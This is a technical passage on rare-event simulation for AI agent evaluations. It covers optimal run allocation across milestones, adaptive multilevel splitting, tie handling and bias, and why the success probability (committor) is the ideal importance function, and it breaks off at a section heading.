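An evaluator may have to keep an uneven set of milestones, perhaps because these are the only points at which a script can check progress. The number of runs at each can still vary. Write $a_k = (1-p_k)/p_k$, and let $c_k$ be the average cost of a run in stage $k$ and $n_k$ the number of runs there. The problem is to minimise the first-order variance $\sum a_k/n_k$ for a fixed total cost $C = \sum c_k n_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

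$$\left(\sum_k \frac{a_k}{n_k}\right)\left(\sum_k c_k n_k\right)\;\ge\;\left(\sum_k\sqrt{a_k c_k}\right)^2,$$

with equality only when $a_k/n_k$ is proportional to $c_k n_k$. The best allocation is therefore

$$n_k \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p_k}{p_k\,c_k}},$$

and the variance it achieves is $\left(\sum\sqrt{a_kc_k}\right)^2/C$. With equal costs this is the square-root rule of Garvels and Kroese. At the optimum, one more unit of spending reduces the variance by the same amount in every stage.

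Shortle and Chen (2008), in *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, give a simpler rule in which $n_k\sqrt{c_kp_k}$ is the same at every level. The rule replaces $1-p_k$ with 1, which makes little difference when all the probabilities are small. But it wastes runs on easy milestones, assigning some even to a milestone that the agent always passes. Shortle, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal splitting for rare-event simulation*, warn that making the same number of copies at all levels can even increase the variance.

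For the mixed sequence with equal costs, each milestone with probability 0.05 should get 2.18 times as many runs as one with probability 0.2. Out of 600 runs, each hard milestone gets 137 and each easy one gets 63. This allocation lowers the first-order variance from 0.69 to 0.61 and the exact variance from 0.90 to 0.78, closing a little over half of the gap to the even sequence in both cases. It also lowers the chance of a zero estimate from 1.8% to 0.3%.

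Differences in how much budget runs use can cancel this adjustment completely. If a run at a hard milestone uses 4.75 times as much budget as a run at an easy one, equal numbers of runs at each milestone are optimal for the mixed sequence. Such a ratio is quite plausible for an agent that tends to use up its remaining budget before failing, since most runs at a hard milestone fail. Pass rates alone therefore don't justify moving runs to the hard milestones.

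Giving the easy stages too few runs is also risky. With 63 runs and a conditional probability of 0.2, about 13 runs pass, and all 137 runs of a following hard stage must start from those 13 entrance states. If those states differ in their chance of success, the small sample adds variance that the formula leaves out. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) describes earlier work by Melas in which the amount of copying depends on the current state, with more effort where the future contribution to the estimate is more uncertain.

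For the half-certain sequence, the rule assigns 200 runs to each hard milestone and none to the others. In practice, this removes the certain milestones as levels, and runs continue through them. If the runs don't take more compute as a result, the first-order variance halves to 1.49, the exact variance falls from 6.88 to 2.34, and the chance of a zero falls from 75% to 35%.

Removing a level can also help when a milestone is merely easy. Take two consecutive stages with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 200 runs of equal cost. Dividing the runs evenly between them gives a variance contribution of 0.091, and the best allocation gives 0.056. Merging the two stages into one with probability 0.09 gives 0.051.

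No division of the 600 runs among the milestones would give an accurate estimate. Even if all of them could go to the hard milestone, that stage alone would have a relative variance of 984. Reducing its relative error to 10% would take 59 million runs.

### Using pilot runs

The allocation depends on the $p_k$, which the experimenter doesn't know yet. Shortle and Chen propose making some initial runs at each stage, estimating the probabilities from them, and then allocating the remaining runs. After the first stage, the initial runs need entrance states to start from, so the pilot has to be a small splitting experiment itself.

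The estimates can be rough because the rule uses only their square roots. If a pilot put the hard milestones of the mixed sequence at 0.1 instead of 0.05, the experimenter would assign 120 runs to each hard milestone and 80 to each easy one, and the variance would be only 3% above the minimum. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), writing about blackouts in power systems, calculate that estimating a rare probability to within a factor of two with 95% confidence takes 11 occurrences. At a milestone with probability 0.05, that would mean about 220 pilot runs, more than the 137 the stage gets in the main experiment. Three or four passes are a more sensible target when the pilot only has to guide the allocation.

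One sensible procedure is to run each stage until it has a few passes or reaches a preset limit. A stage that reaches the limit with no passes may be a bottleneck. Its observed pass rate of zero should not go into the allocation formula, because the result would be an infinite number of runs. It is better to look for an intermediate level before adding more runs.

Adding the pilot runs to the final data introduces a small upward bias. If a pilot has too many passes by chance, the stage looks easy and gets few further runs, so the lucky result keeps a large share of the total. A pilot with too few passes leads to more runs, which dilute its result. The simplest remedy is to use the pilot only for planning. If its runs are too valuable to discard, the experimenter can average the pilot and main estimates with weights chosen in advance.

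A pilot run can also help to place the levels. Jegourel and colleagues recommend a first run that uses little compute and chooses its levels as it goes, followed by a larger experiment with those levels fixed. They note that users without such information typically space levels equally on the score, and that in the worst case the conditional probability of passing one level is then so low that no run passes it.

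### When a hard step has no natural intermediate point

A level inside the bottleneck is worth looking hard for, because even a badly placed one can greatly reduce the variance. Suppose 600 runs that use equal compute go to the hard step alone, where one undivided stage gives a relative variance of 984. An intermediate level that divides the step into two equal parts, each with probability 0.0013 and 300 runs, reduces this to about 12. If the new level is much too early, so that runs reach it with probability 0.1 and then complete the step with probability 1 in 59,000, the relative variance is about 200, which is still nearly five times lower than with no intermediate level.

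Sometimes the intermediate progress exists but the score does not reflect it. In the experiment with four components, the coarse score measures how many events separate the current state from a breakdown, but leaves out the timers that determine when each component will fail or return to service. Two states can therefore have the same score even if a breakdown is still possible from one and the timers make it impossible from the other. Moving the thresholds on the coarse score cannot separate these states. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* builds a finer score by working backwards from the breakdown and recording which timer values could lead to it. With the same 50,000 runs that had produced only zeros, tracing back ten steps gave an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{-7} \pm 2.6 \times 10^{-7}$, a range that includes the true value.

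More detail helps only up to a point. About ten timer events lead to the breakdown, so going back 22 steps added layers that had no bearing on it. In 30 minutes of computing, the 22-step version completed fewer than half as many runs as the ten-step version. Its margin of error was more than three times as wide, and its interval did not contain the true value.

Some steps cannot be divided. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) states that splitting relies on rare events that arise from a sequence of less rare ones. If an agent has to guess a random access code in one try, there is no partial success at which to copy the run. Saving states at fixed times during such a step doesn't help by itself, because nothing distinguishes the promising runs from the others. But it can reduce the compute each attempt takes if the outcome depends on the last few actions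 and the copies start just before them. The experimenter should then use many different saved states, because copies of the same state share everything that happened before the save.

If the step is a single random choice with a known probability, using that probability is better than estimating it by sampling. Importance sampling is another option when the experimenter can make the right choice more likely. Otherwise, the result should be an upper limit instead of an estimate. With no passes in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of passing is about $3/n$. After 600 failures the limit is 0.5%, and lowering it to the bottleneck's true value of 0.0000017 would take about 1.8 million failures.

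## Choosing the levels from the runs themselves

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets each level during the simulation, without a pilot experiment, placing it just high enough that a chosen number of the current runs fail to pass it. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), adaptive levels appeared in the 2000s under the names adaptive multilevel splitting, subset simulation and nested sampling. The method automatically makes the conditional probabilities nearly equal if the score can take many values. When the score only counts a few milestones, many runs share the same value, so the method has few levels to choose from.

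### The algorithm

The method keeps $N$ runs in play and rates each by the highest value of $h$ that it reached before it ended.

1. Make $N$ runs from the start, each until it succeeds or fails, and save their states along the way.
2. Find the $k$-th lowest of the $N$ scores. This is the new level. Discard every run that did not get above it.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a survivor drawn at random. The copy restarts from the survivor's first state above the level and continues with fresh randomness until it succeeds or fails.
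4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until fewer than $k$ runs fall short of the event.

If no two runs have the same score, each round keeps a fraction $1-k/N$ of them. With $k=1$, the procedure ends when all $N$ runs have succeeded, and after $J$ rounds the estimate is

$$\hat P = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{J}.$$

For example, suppose a progress score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent has completed the task. The first five runs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

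| Round | Discarded score | Replacement's score | Scores after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

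The estimate is $0.8^8$, or about 0.17. Thirteen plain runs would have been about as precise for an event this common. The intermediate rounds also give estimates for lower scores. The fourth level was 0.5, so the estimated chance of scoring above 0.5 is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41.

The experimenter does not know in advance where a copy will have to restart, so an agent's state has to be saved after every turn, not just when it enters one of a few fixed levels. SPROUT already does this.

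Subset simulation applies the same idea to random objects that do not develop over time, such as a random assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula. These objects have no earlier moment to restart from, so the method copies a survivor and changes the copy at random while keeping its score above the level.

### Why the conditional probabilities come out equal

With $k=1$, each level is the lowest score among $N$ runs, so about one run in $N$ should fail to pass it. The scores, and therefore the levels, are closer together where progress is hard than where it is easy.

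The variance follows from a change of scale. We replace each score $x$ by $t=-\ln G(x)$, where $G(x)$ is the chance that an unaided run scores above $x$. This puts the rare event at $t=-\ln P$. We assume that no two runs tie below the event, and that each replacement behaves like an independent run that happened to pass the level. On the new scale, the scores of unaided runs are exponentially distributed with mean 1. Because this distribution is memoryless, after every round the distances of the $N$ runs above the current level are again independent and exponential with mean 1. The shortest of these distances has mean $1/N$, so each level is on average $1/N$ above the last.

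Steps of this kind make $J$ a Poisson variable with mean $-N\ln P$. For a Poisson variable with mean $\lambda$, the average of $s^J$ is $e^{\lambda(s-1)}$. Setting $s=1-1/N$ shows that the average of the estimate is exactly $P$, and setting $s=(1-1/N)^2$ gives its mean square, $P^{2-1/N}$. The relative variance is therefore

$$P^{-1/N}-1\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln P}{N},$$

the formula given by Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*.

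Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, describe the assumption about replacements as a severe practical limitation and treat the resulting variance as the best the method could achieve. The assumption holds for a one-dimensional process that cannot jump over a level, because all runs then enter a level in the same state. For it to hold for an agent, all the states in which runs enter a level would have to be equally promising.

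Under these ideal conditions, estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 10% requires maintaining about 1,390 runs at a time. Including replacements, this takes about 20,600 runs, compared with 29,500 for nine ideally placed levels under fixed effort. The adaptive method needs fewer runs because it keeps the survivors instead of starting every run again at each level. However, each adaptive run continues until it succeeds or fails, while a fixed-effort run can stop at the next level, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of run take the same amount of computation.

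### Discarding more than one run at a time

With $k=1$, about 19,200 of those runs must be done one after another. If each lasted an hour, the experiment would take more than two years.

Discarding half the runs in each round removes most of this delay. The conditional probabilities are then about 1/2, and the formula for independent stages gives a relative variance of about $19.9/N$, compared with $13.8/N$ for $k=1$. A relative error of 10% requires an $N$ of about 2,000. The total is about 20,900 runs, 2% more than before, but the runs within each of the 20 batches can be done in parallel. This calculation treats the levels as fixed in advance. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) justify this for large $N$ by proving, for subset simulation, that adaptive levels give the same asymptotic variance as fixed levels in the best positions.

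Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset find that $k=1$ is best for both variance and computation when $N$ is large and $k$ stays fixed. They measure computation by the number of runs, not by how long the experimenter waits, so a much larger $k$ is usually better for agents with long tasks.

### Whether adaptive levels bias the estimate

The algorithm uses the same runs to set a level and to estimate the chance of passing it, which could easily introduce bias. Walter notes that some versions are biased. These versions fix a conditional probability, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, and put the level at the corresponding estimated quantile of the scores. Cérou and Guyader show that their quantile-based method is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to $P$ as $N$ grows.

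*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) proves the stronger result that the algorithm above gives an unbiased estimate for any importance function, any $N$ and any $k$. The theorem applies to processes that move in discrete steps, which suits an agent that works in turns. For continuous-time processes, *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* states that existing implementations are generally biased.

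The proof resembles the one for fixed levels. Each round leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged, provided that the choice of level uses no information about what runs did after passing it. The $k$-th lowest score meets this condition, because checking whether it is at most $z$ only requires following each run until it first exceeds $z$. The rest of a survivor's run does not affect the choice, so it remains an ordinary continuation from that point, equivalent to its copies. Setting the level to the average score of all the runs would break the condition, because the average depends on how far the best runs went.

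Bréhier and colleagues recommend averaging the results of many small parallel experiments, but as with fixed levels, the experiments should not be too small. When $P$ is one in a million, the ideal relative variance is 0.0139 for one experiment with 1,000 runs in play, 0.0148 for the average of ten experiments with 100 runs each, and 0.0298 for the average of a hundred experiments with ten runs each. A typical single experiment with ten runs gives only about half the true value.

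Pooling the numbers of rounds would recover the lost precision in the ideal case. *Moving Particles* (2014) points out that the total number of rounds in $K$ experiments has a Poisson distribution with mean $-KN\ln P$, just as in one experiment with $KN$ runs. The pooled estimate is $1-1/(KN)$ raised to the total number of rounds. But the pooled estimate relies on the Poisson distribution, whereas the average of the $K$ separate estimates remains unbiased even when the entrance states differ.

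### When many runs have the same score

Two runs can tie even if the score is very fine-grained. Suppose the level is 0.40 and a survivor jumps in one turn from 0.35 to 0.52, its highest score. A copy restarts at 0.52, and if it never scores higher, both runs have the same highest score. An agent that can write a whole module in one turn will often make such jumps.

With milestones, ties are unavoidable. In the earlier example with three levels and 200 runs, 180 runs fail to reach the first milestone and share a score of zero. Even with $k=1$, the algorithm must discard all 180, so its first pass rate is 20/200. If the later counts also match that example, the next two rounds discard 170 and 184 runs, and the estimate is again 0.0012. Adaptive splitting is then equivalent to ordinary splitting with a level at every milestone, and it cannot place a level inside a difficult step.

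If all $N$ runs tie below the event, there are no survivors to copy and the estimate is zero, just as it is when no run passes a fixed level. If only 1% of runs pass a milestone, this happens to 100 independent runs with probability 37%.

Bréhier and colleagues' theorem requires four things of the implementation:

- It must discard every run at or below the level, even if there are more than $k$.
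- Each copy must restart from the first state strictly above the level.
- If a round discards $K$ runs, the estimate must be multiplied by $(N-K)/N$, not by $(N-k)/N$.
- At the end, the estimate must also be multiplied by the fraction of runs that actually reached the event.

Mistakes in these details can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. If the program counted all 534 discarded runs in the milestone example as separate rounds, its estimate would be $(1-1/200)^{534} \approx 0.069$, which is 57 times too high.

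Bréhier and colleagues tested two faulty versions on a random walk that drifts away from its target. They used time steps large enough to make ties common and repeated each experiment six million times. These are the average estimates with 100 runs in play and $k=1$:

| Treatment of ties | True value 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | True value 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Discards only one of the tied runs | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
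| Also allows restarts exactly at the level | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

They attribute the low estimates to extra rounds, each of which multiplies the estimate by another $1-1/N$. With smaller time steps, ties become rarer and the bias disappears.

One of their variants avoids ties by copying the survivor only up to the state just before it passed the level, then repeating the next step until the result is above the level. If the score is continuous, the copies get different scores. This prevents the algorithm from running out of survivors, but the repeated steps can take a lot of compute. The variant does not help with milestones, because all states between two milestones still have the same score.

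Walter shows that restarts exactly at a tied score can also give an unbiased estimate if the formula changes. If the algorithm discards $r$ runs in total at one score before all $N$ have passed it, the factor for that score is

$$\frac{N-1}{N-1+r}.$$

At a milestone with pass probability 0.1 and 200 runs in play, $r$ is about 1,800 and the factor is close to the correct 0.1. The original formula would give 0.00012. This version never returns zero, because it keeps restarting runs until they pass. With pass probability $p$, its relative variance is about $(1-p)/N$ instead of $(1-p)/(Np)$, but it needs $1/p$ times as many replacements, so the two versions are equally precise per replacement run. Walter's proof assumes independent draws at each level, so it does not cover copies that share a few entrance states.

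His third method gives each run a random number to break ties. A replacement that has the same score adds to the count only if its number is higher than the last one counted. This restores the Poisson distribution and the original formula, although the random numbers are unrelated to which of the tied runs is more promising.

### Why adaptation cannot correct a poor ranking

Adaptive levels, like fixed ones, divide the score's ranking of states without changing it. If the score is the amount of code an agent has written, a run that quickly produces a large program with a fatal design error ranks above a slower run with a sound design. The algorithm discards the slower run first, whatever levels it chooses. The estimate remains unbiased only because a sound run occasionally survives and makes it very high.

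Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that for large $N$ the relative variance is at least $-\ln(P)/N$, and that a bad score can make it much larger. The number of rounds can't be used to tell a good score from a bad one, because it is close to $-N\ln P$ for both when $N$ is large enough. Equal pass rates can't be used either, because the algorithm produces them with any score that has few ties.

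## The best importance function is the probability of success

The ideal importance function ranks states by $q(x)$, the probability that a run now in state $x$ completes the task. Runs that enter the same level are then equally likely to succeed, as the variance formulas for independent stages assume. If states are ranked in a different order, runs with low and high chances of success can enter the same level, and making more copies of them does not remove the variance this causes. Nobody knows $q$ beforehand, because its value at the start of the task is $P$, the probability being estimated.

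### Variance that copying cannot remove

Suppose a task has two levels, and the second is completion. Suppose also that $A$ runs reach the first level and each is restarted $R$ times, so there are $n = RA$ restarts. Let $p_2(x)$ be the chance that a restart from entrance state $x$ succeeds, and let $p_2$ be its average over the entrance states in which runs arrive.

Given the entrance state $X$, the number of its copies that succeed is binomial, with mean $R\,p_2(X)$ and variance $R\,p_2(X)(1-p_2(X))$. The total variance of this number is the average of the conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean:

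$$R\,\big[p_2(1-p_2)-\mathrm{Var}(p_2(X))\big]+R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_2(X)).$$

The pass rate $\hat p_2$ is the sum of $A$ such numbers divided by $n$. Its variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_2)=\frac{p_2(1-p_2)+(R-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_2(X))}{n}.$$

Garvels and colleagues build their theory of the importance function on this formula. The first term is the ordinary binomial variance. For a given $p_2$, only the second term depends on the importance function, because the function determines which states share a level. Replacing $R$ with $n/A$ shows what more copying can achieve:

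$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_2)=\frac{p_2(1-p_2)-\mathrm{Var}(p_2(X))}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_2(X))}{A}.$$

More restarts shrink the first part but don't change the second, which only more arrivals can reduce. The derivation treats $A$ as fixed, although in a real experiment it varies between repetitions.

### Seven runs at a milestone

Suppose seven runs of a coding agent reach a milestone, and the evaluator restarts them 100 times in total. Nine in ten arrivals are sloppy, meaning that the program passes the milestone's test but has a hidden fault, and the agent will complete the task with probability 0.001. One in ten is careful, and the agent will complete the task with probability 0.5. The average success probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051, and its variance between entrance states is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.499² = 0.0224.

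With about 14.3 copies per state, the formula gives a standard error of 0.059, larger than the quantity being estimated. The binomial formula alone would give 0.022. The 100 restarts are only as informative as 14 restarts from 14 separate arrivals. Even unlimited restarts from the same seven states would leave a standard error of 0.057.

The probability that none of the seven arrivals is careful is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. In that case, there is a 90% chance that all 100 restarts fail. An evaluator who then applied the $3/n$ rule would conclude that the success rate is below 3%, when it is 5.1%. The rule requires independent attempts, but the 100 restarts share only seven starting points. If one arrival is careful, the expected pass rate is 0.072, and if two are, it is 0.144. No mixture of seven arrivals has an expected pass rate close to the true 5.1%.

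The pass counts for individual states can reveal the problem. Suppose seven states get 14 restarts each, and one state produces all seven successes. The counts then have a variance of 7, whereas equally promising states would give a variance of about 0.9. But this check works only if at least one careful run reached the level, because seven sloppy runs would have similar counts.

To see the effect on the whole estimate, suppose 7% of runs from the start reach the milestone, so that $P$ = 0.0036. If all runs cost the same, an evaluator who can afford 200 has these options:

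| Design | Runs from the start | Restarts | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 200 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Level at the milestone | 100 | 100 | 1.48 |
| Level at the milestone, fewer copies | 157 | 43 | 1.12 |
| Level that excludes sloppy arrivals | 180 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Level where every entrance state has $q$ = 0.06 | 100 | 100 | 0.34 |

With 100 restarts from the milestone, splitting is slightly worse than plain repetition. Making fewer copies helps, because more of the budget then goes to finding new arrivals. If all arrivals had the same chance of success, the best number of copies per arrival would be about 17, but for this mixture it is about four.

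In the fourth design, the evaluator adds a test that detects the hidden fault. A run reaches the level when it passes this test, though a sloppy run that completes the task anyway reaches the level on completion. This separates the two kinds of arrival, but only 0.7% of runs pass the first stage. The last design needs a score that reflects careful work before the milestone, for instance by checking whether the agent has written its own tests. The evaluator can then copy promising runs before they reach the milestone.

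A ranking by $q$ would put careful arrivals at 0.5, the start of the task at 0.0036 and sloppy arrivals at 0.001. A sloppy run is less likely to complete the task than a fresh attempt, even though it has passed a milestone.

### The equal-chance rule

In the two-stage formula, the second term vanishes when $p_2(x)$ is the same for every entrance state. Garvels and colleagues therefore recommend an importance function for which the chance of reaching the next level does not depend on where a run entered the current one. They extend the rule to $m$ levels by induction. If the rule is the best choice for $k$ stages, adding one more stage leaves only the last intermediate level to choose, which is the two-stage problem again. When the rule holds at every level, the stages are independent.

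The variance formula of Lagnoux and Lezaud for fixed splitting leads to the same conclusion for all the levels at once. The part of the relative variance that comes from differences between entrance states is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(\frac1{A_k}-\frac1{B_k}\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(X_k))}{\big(E\,q(X_k)\big)^2},$$

where $X_k$ is the entrance state at level $k$, $A_k$ is the average number of runs that arrive there, and $B_k$ is the average number of restarts from it. As long as each arrival gets more than one copy, no term is negative, and the sum is zero only if $q$ is constant across the entrance states of every level.

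This formula contains the probability of completing the whole task, whereas the rule refers to the probability of reaching the next level. The two can differ at a single level, because two states may be equally likely to reach the next milestone while one tends to arrive in a state from which finishing the task is much less likely. But if the rule holds at every level, $q$ is also constant across the entrance states of each level, because from any entrance state at level $k$ it equals $p_{k+1}p_{k+2}\cdots p_m$.

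Lagnoux and Lezaud illustrate this problem with a level that 51% of runs reach. Half of all runs enter it in a region where the chance of success is 0.001, and another 1% enter where it is 0.1. Most of the successes come from the smaller group, even though nearly all the runs that reach the level are in the larger one. If an experiment starts with 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them enter the better region.

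The rule need not hold exactly. If the largest value of $q$ among the entrance states of a level is at most $r$ times the smallest, the relative variance of $q$ there is at most $(r-1)^2/(4r)$. The worst case is a mixture of states at the two extremes. Take an event with probability one in a million and six levels with conditional probability 0.1, where on average 20 runs arrive at each intermediate level and each gets ten copies. The unavoidable part of the relative variance is then 0.27, and differences between entrance states can add at most the following:

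| Largest $q$ divided by smallest $q$ at each level | Added relative variance, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 5.5 |

Differences of a factor of two hardly matter. The careful and sloppy arrivals differ by a factor of 500.

### Why ranking by q satisfies the rule

Put levels at fixed values of $q$, and suppose for now that runs cannot jump over a level. Every run that enters the level $q = c$ then has exactly the probability $c$ of completing the task. To do so it must first reach the next level, $q = c'$, where its chance of success will be $c'$. Hence

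$$c = \Pr(\text{reach the next level})\times c',$$

and the chance of reaching the next level is $c/c'$ from every entrance state. For example, a run that enters the level $q$ = 0.01 has a one in ten chance of reaching $q$ = 0.1, whatever its files and conversation look like.

Chemists call $q$ the committor: in a simulated reaction, it is the probability that a molecule reaches the product state before it returns to the reactants. Any increasing function of $q$ is equally good for multilevel splitting, because it ranks the states in the same order. A logarithm is convenient for placing the levels. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a version that follows from the work of Garvels and colleagues:

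$$h(x)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{q(x)}{P},$$

with level $k$ at $h = k$. The score is zero at the start, and an increase of one unit means that the chance of success has grown by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The conditional probabilities are thus all $e^{-2}$, and the event itself is at $h = -\ln(P)/2$, which is also the number of levels. If $P$ is one in a million this number is 6.9, so in practice the designer would use seven levels with slightly smaller steps. To get the conditional probability of 0.203 that is optimal when every run costs the same, divide the logarithm by 1.594 instead of 2.

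Some versions of splitting have no levels, and for these the values of the importance function $h$ matter as well as the order in which it ranks the states. In one version that L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe, a run that moves from state $x$ to a better state $y$ is split into $h(y)/h(x)$ copies on average. Here $h$ should be proportional to the probability of success $q$, so that a run becomes two when its chance of success doubles. As $q$ rises from $P$ to 1, this produces about $1/P$ potential copies. The logarithm of $q$ ranks the states in the same order but would produce the wrong number of copies.

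When runs can jump over levels, even a perfect ranking leaves some variance. One agent may cross the level $q = 0.05$ with a small improvement and land at 0.06, while another solves the hardest part of the task in a single turn and lands at 0.5. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the assumption that runs enter each level at exactly the intended $q$ "rarely holds in practice". They add that the usual advice on spacing levels may not be optimal when the chance of reaching the next level depends on the state in which a run enters the current one. If there are only finitely many states, it may be impossible to form levels on which $q$ is constant. Garvels and colleagues point out that finding the best way to group states into levels is then a hard combinatorial problem, even if every value of $q$ is known.

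### Scores that ignore the time left

Because $q$ is a function of the full state, it depends on the remaining time or budget. An agent whose program passes 30 of 40 tests is much more likely to succeed with three hours left than with five minutes left, but a score that only counts passed tests is the same in both cases.

*On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) studies a related problem for adaptive splitting, estimating the chance that some quantity is above a threshold at a fixed final time. The obvious score, the current value of the quantity, can fail because adaptive splitting rates a run by its highest score. A run that exceeds the threshold early counts as having reached the top level even if it falls back before the end. If every run falls back, the estimate is zero.

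The same can happen when evaluators grade an agent on its final files. The agent's program may pass every test halfway through and fail after later edits. Bréhier and Lelièvre avoid the problem with scores that depend on both time and the current value. They choose these scores so that a run can reach the top score only if it is above the threshold at the final time.

### Needing the answer to find the answer

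At the start of the task, $q$ equals $P$, so someone who could calculate $q$ for every state would already know $P$ and have no reason to run an experiment. Cérou and colleagues add that for continuous random processes, finding $q$ typically means solving a partial differential equation, which is much harder than estimating one probability.

Importance sampling has the same difficulty. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) describes $q$ as the optimal importance function for both methods, but generally hard to learn when a state has many dimensions. An experimenter who knew $q$ could multiply the probability of each possible step from $x$ to $y$ by $q(y)/q(x)$. These adjusted probabilities add up to one, because $q(x)$ is the average of $q(y)$ over the next step. Every run would then succeed with a likelihood ratio of exactly $P$, so the estimate would have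 no variance. Splitting would still have some variance with $q$ as the importance function, because runs pass each level by chance.

Splitting, on the other hand, can work well with a very rough estimate of $q$. It needs only the order of the states, so estimates that are all a thousand times too small still give a perfect ranking. Errors matter only when they differ between states with the same score. If every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, two states with equal estimates can differ in $q$ by at most a factor of four. In the six-level example above, this adds at most 0.13 to the relative variance, ignoring jumps.

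Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis*, find a weaker requirement than knowing $q$ for events whose probability falls exponentially as the problem is scaled up. The number of copies grows more slowly than exponentially if and only if a certain multiple of the importance function is a subsolution of a related optimisation problem. Roughly, a move between states must not raise the score by more than the move's difficulty, measured on a logarithmic scale. A score that gives too much credit for easy progress produces too many copies.

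Since the estimate is unbiased under any ranking, Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest running the experiment with two different scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. If they don't, at least one of the intervals is misleading. Overlap is weaker evidence, because if neither score separates careful runs from sloppy ones, both experiments will often miss the careful runs.

### The best and worst variance

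For adaptive splitting that discards one of its $N$ runs at a time, Cérou and colleagues calculate how much the choice of score can matter. Let $s$ be the fraction of unaided runs that reach a given level, which falls from 1 at the start to $P$ at the event, and let $v(s)$ be the variance of $q$ among the entrance states at that level. For large $N$, their result can be written as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\approx\frac1N\left[-P^2\ln P+2\int_P^1 s\,v(s)\,ds\right].$$

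The integral is the adaptive counterpart of the sum over levels in the formula of Lagnoux and Lezaud. If the score is $q$ or an increasing function of it, $v(s)$ is zero everywhere and only the first term remains. That term, $-P^2\ln(P)/N$, is the lower bound on the variance and equals the variance under the ideal conditions described earlier.

For the upper bound, the average of $q$ at a level that a fraction $s$ of runs reaches must be $P/s$. A quantity between 0 and 1 with this average varies most when it takes only the values 0 and 1, and its variance is then $(P/s)(1-P/s)$. Every run that enters the level is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, and the score gives no sign of which. Putting this variance into the integral gives

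$$\frac{2P(1-P)+P^2\ln P}{N}\;\le\;\frac{2P(1-P)}{N}.$$

This bound is twice the variance of $N$ plain runs. Suppose an agent's choice of design in the first turn determines whether it succeeds, but the score measures only how much code it has written. The number of runs that choose a workable design varies by chance, as in plain repetition, and this contributes a variance of $P(1-P)/N$. Random copying then duplicates some good runs but not others, which adds nearly as much variance again.

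The ratio between the two bounds grows as the event becomes rarer, from about 290 at $P = 0.001$ to about 145,000 at $P = 10^{-6}$. The variance is still finite in the worst case, whereas Cérou and colleagues note that a bad choice in importance sampling can make it infinite.

The factor of two compares experiments with equal $N$, which is not a fair comparison of cost. Adaptive splitting also makes about $-N\ln P$ replacements, whatever the score. For $P$ = 0.001 and $N$ = 1,000, this is roughly 6,900 extra runs:

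| Method | Total runs | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Plain repetition | 7,900 | 0.13 |
| Adaptive splitting, best score | 7,900 | 0.007 |
| Adaptive splitting, worst score | 7,900 | 2.0 |

For the same number of runs, splitting is about 16 times worse than plain repetition with the worst score and about 18 times better with the best. The true penalty is somewhat smaller if replacements take less computation because they start partway through the task. For an event with probability one in a million, splitting is about 30 times worse with the worst score and nearly 5,000 times better with the best.

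The proof of these bounds assumes that the process moves continuously and that the score changes continuously with the state. It also assumes that a run that touches a level immediately goes above it, and that every possible starting state has some chance of success, so a real process can approach the upper bound but not reach it. These conditions rule out ties and jumps, so an agent that works in turns and is scored by milestones does not meet them. For such an agent, the bounds are only a guide to how much the score could matter.

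They also apply to the limit of large $N$ with $P$ fixed. For finite $N$, Cérou and colleagues prove only that the mean squared error is at most $6/N$. With $P$ = 0.001 and $N$ = 1,000, that bound allows a relative variance of up to 6,000, so the factor of two is not guaranteed in a small experiment.

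## What happens when the score favours the wrong route

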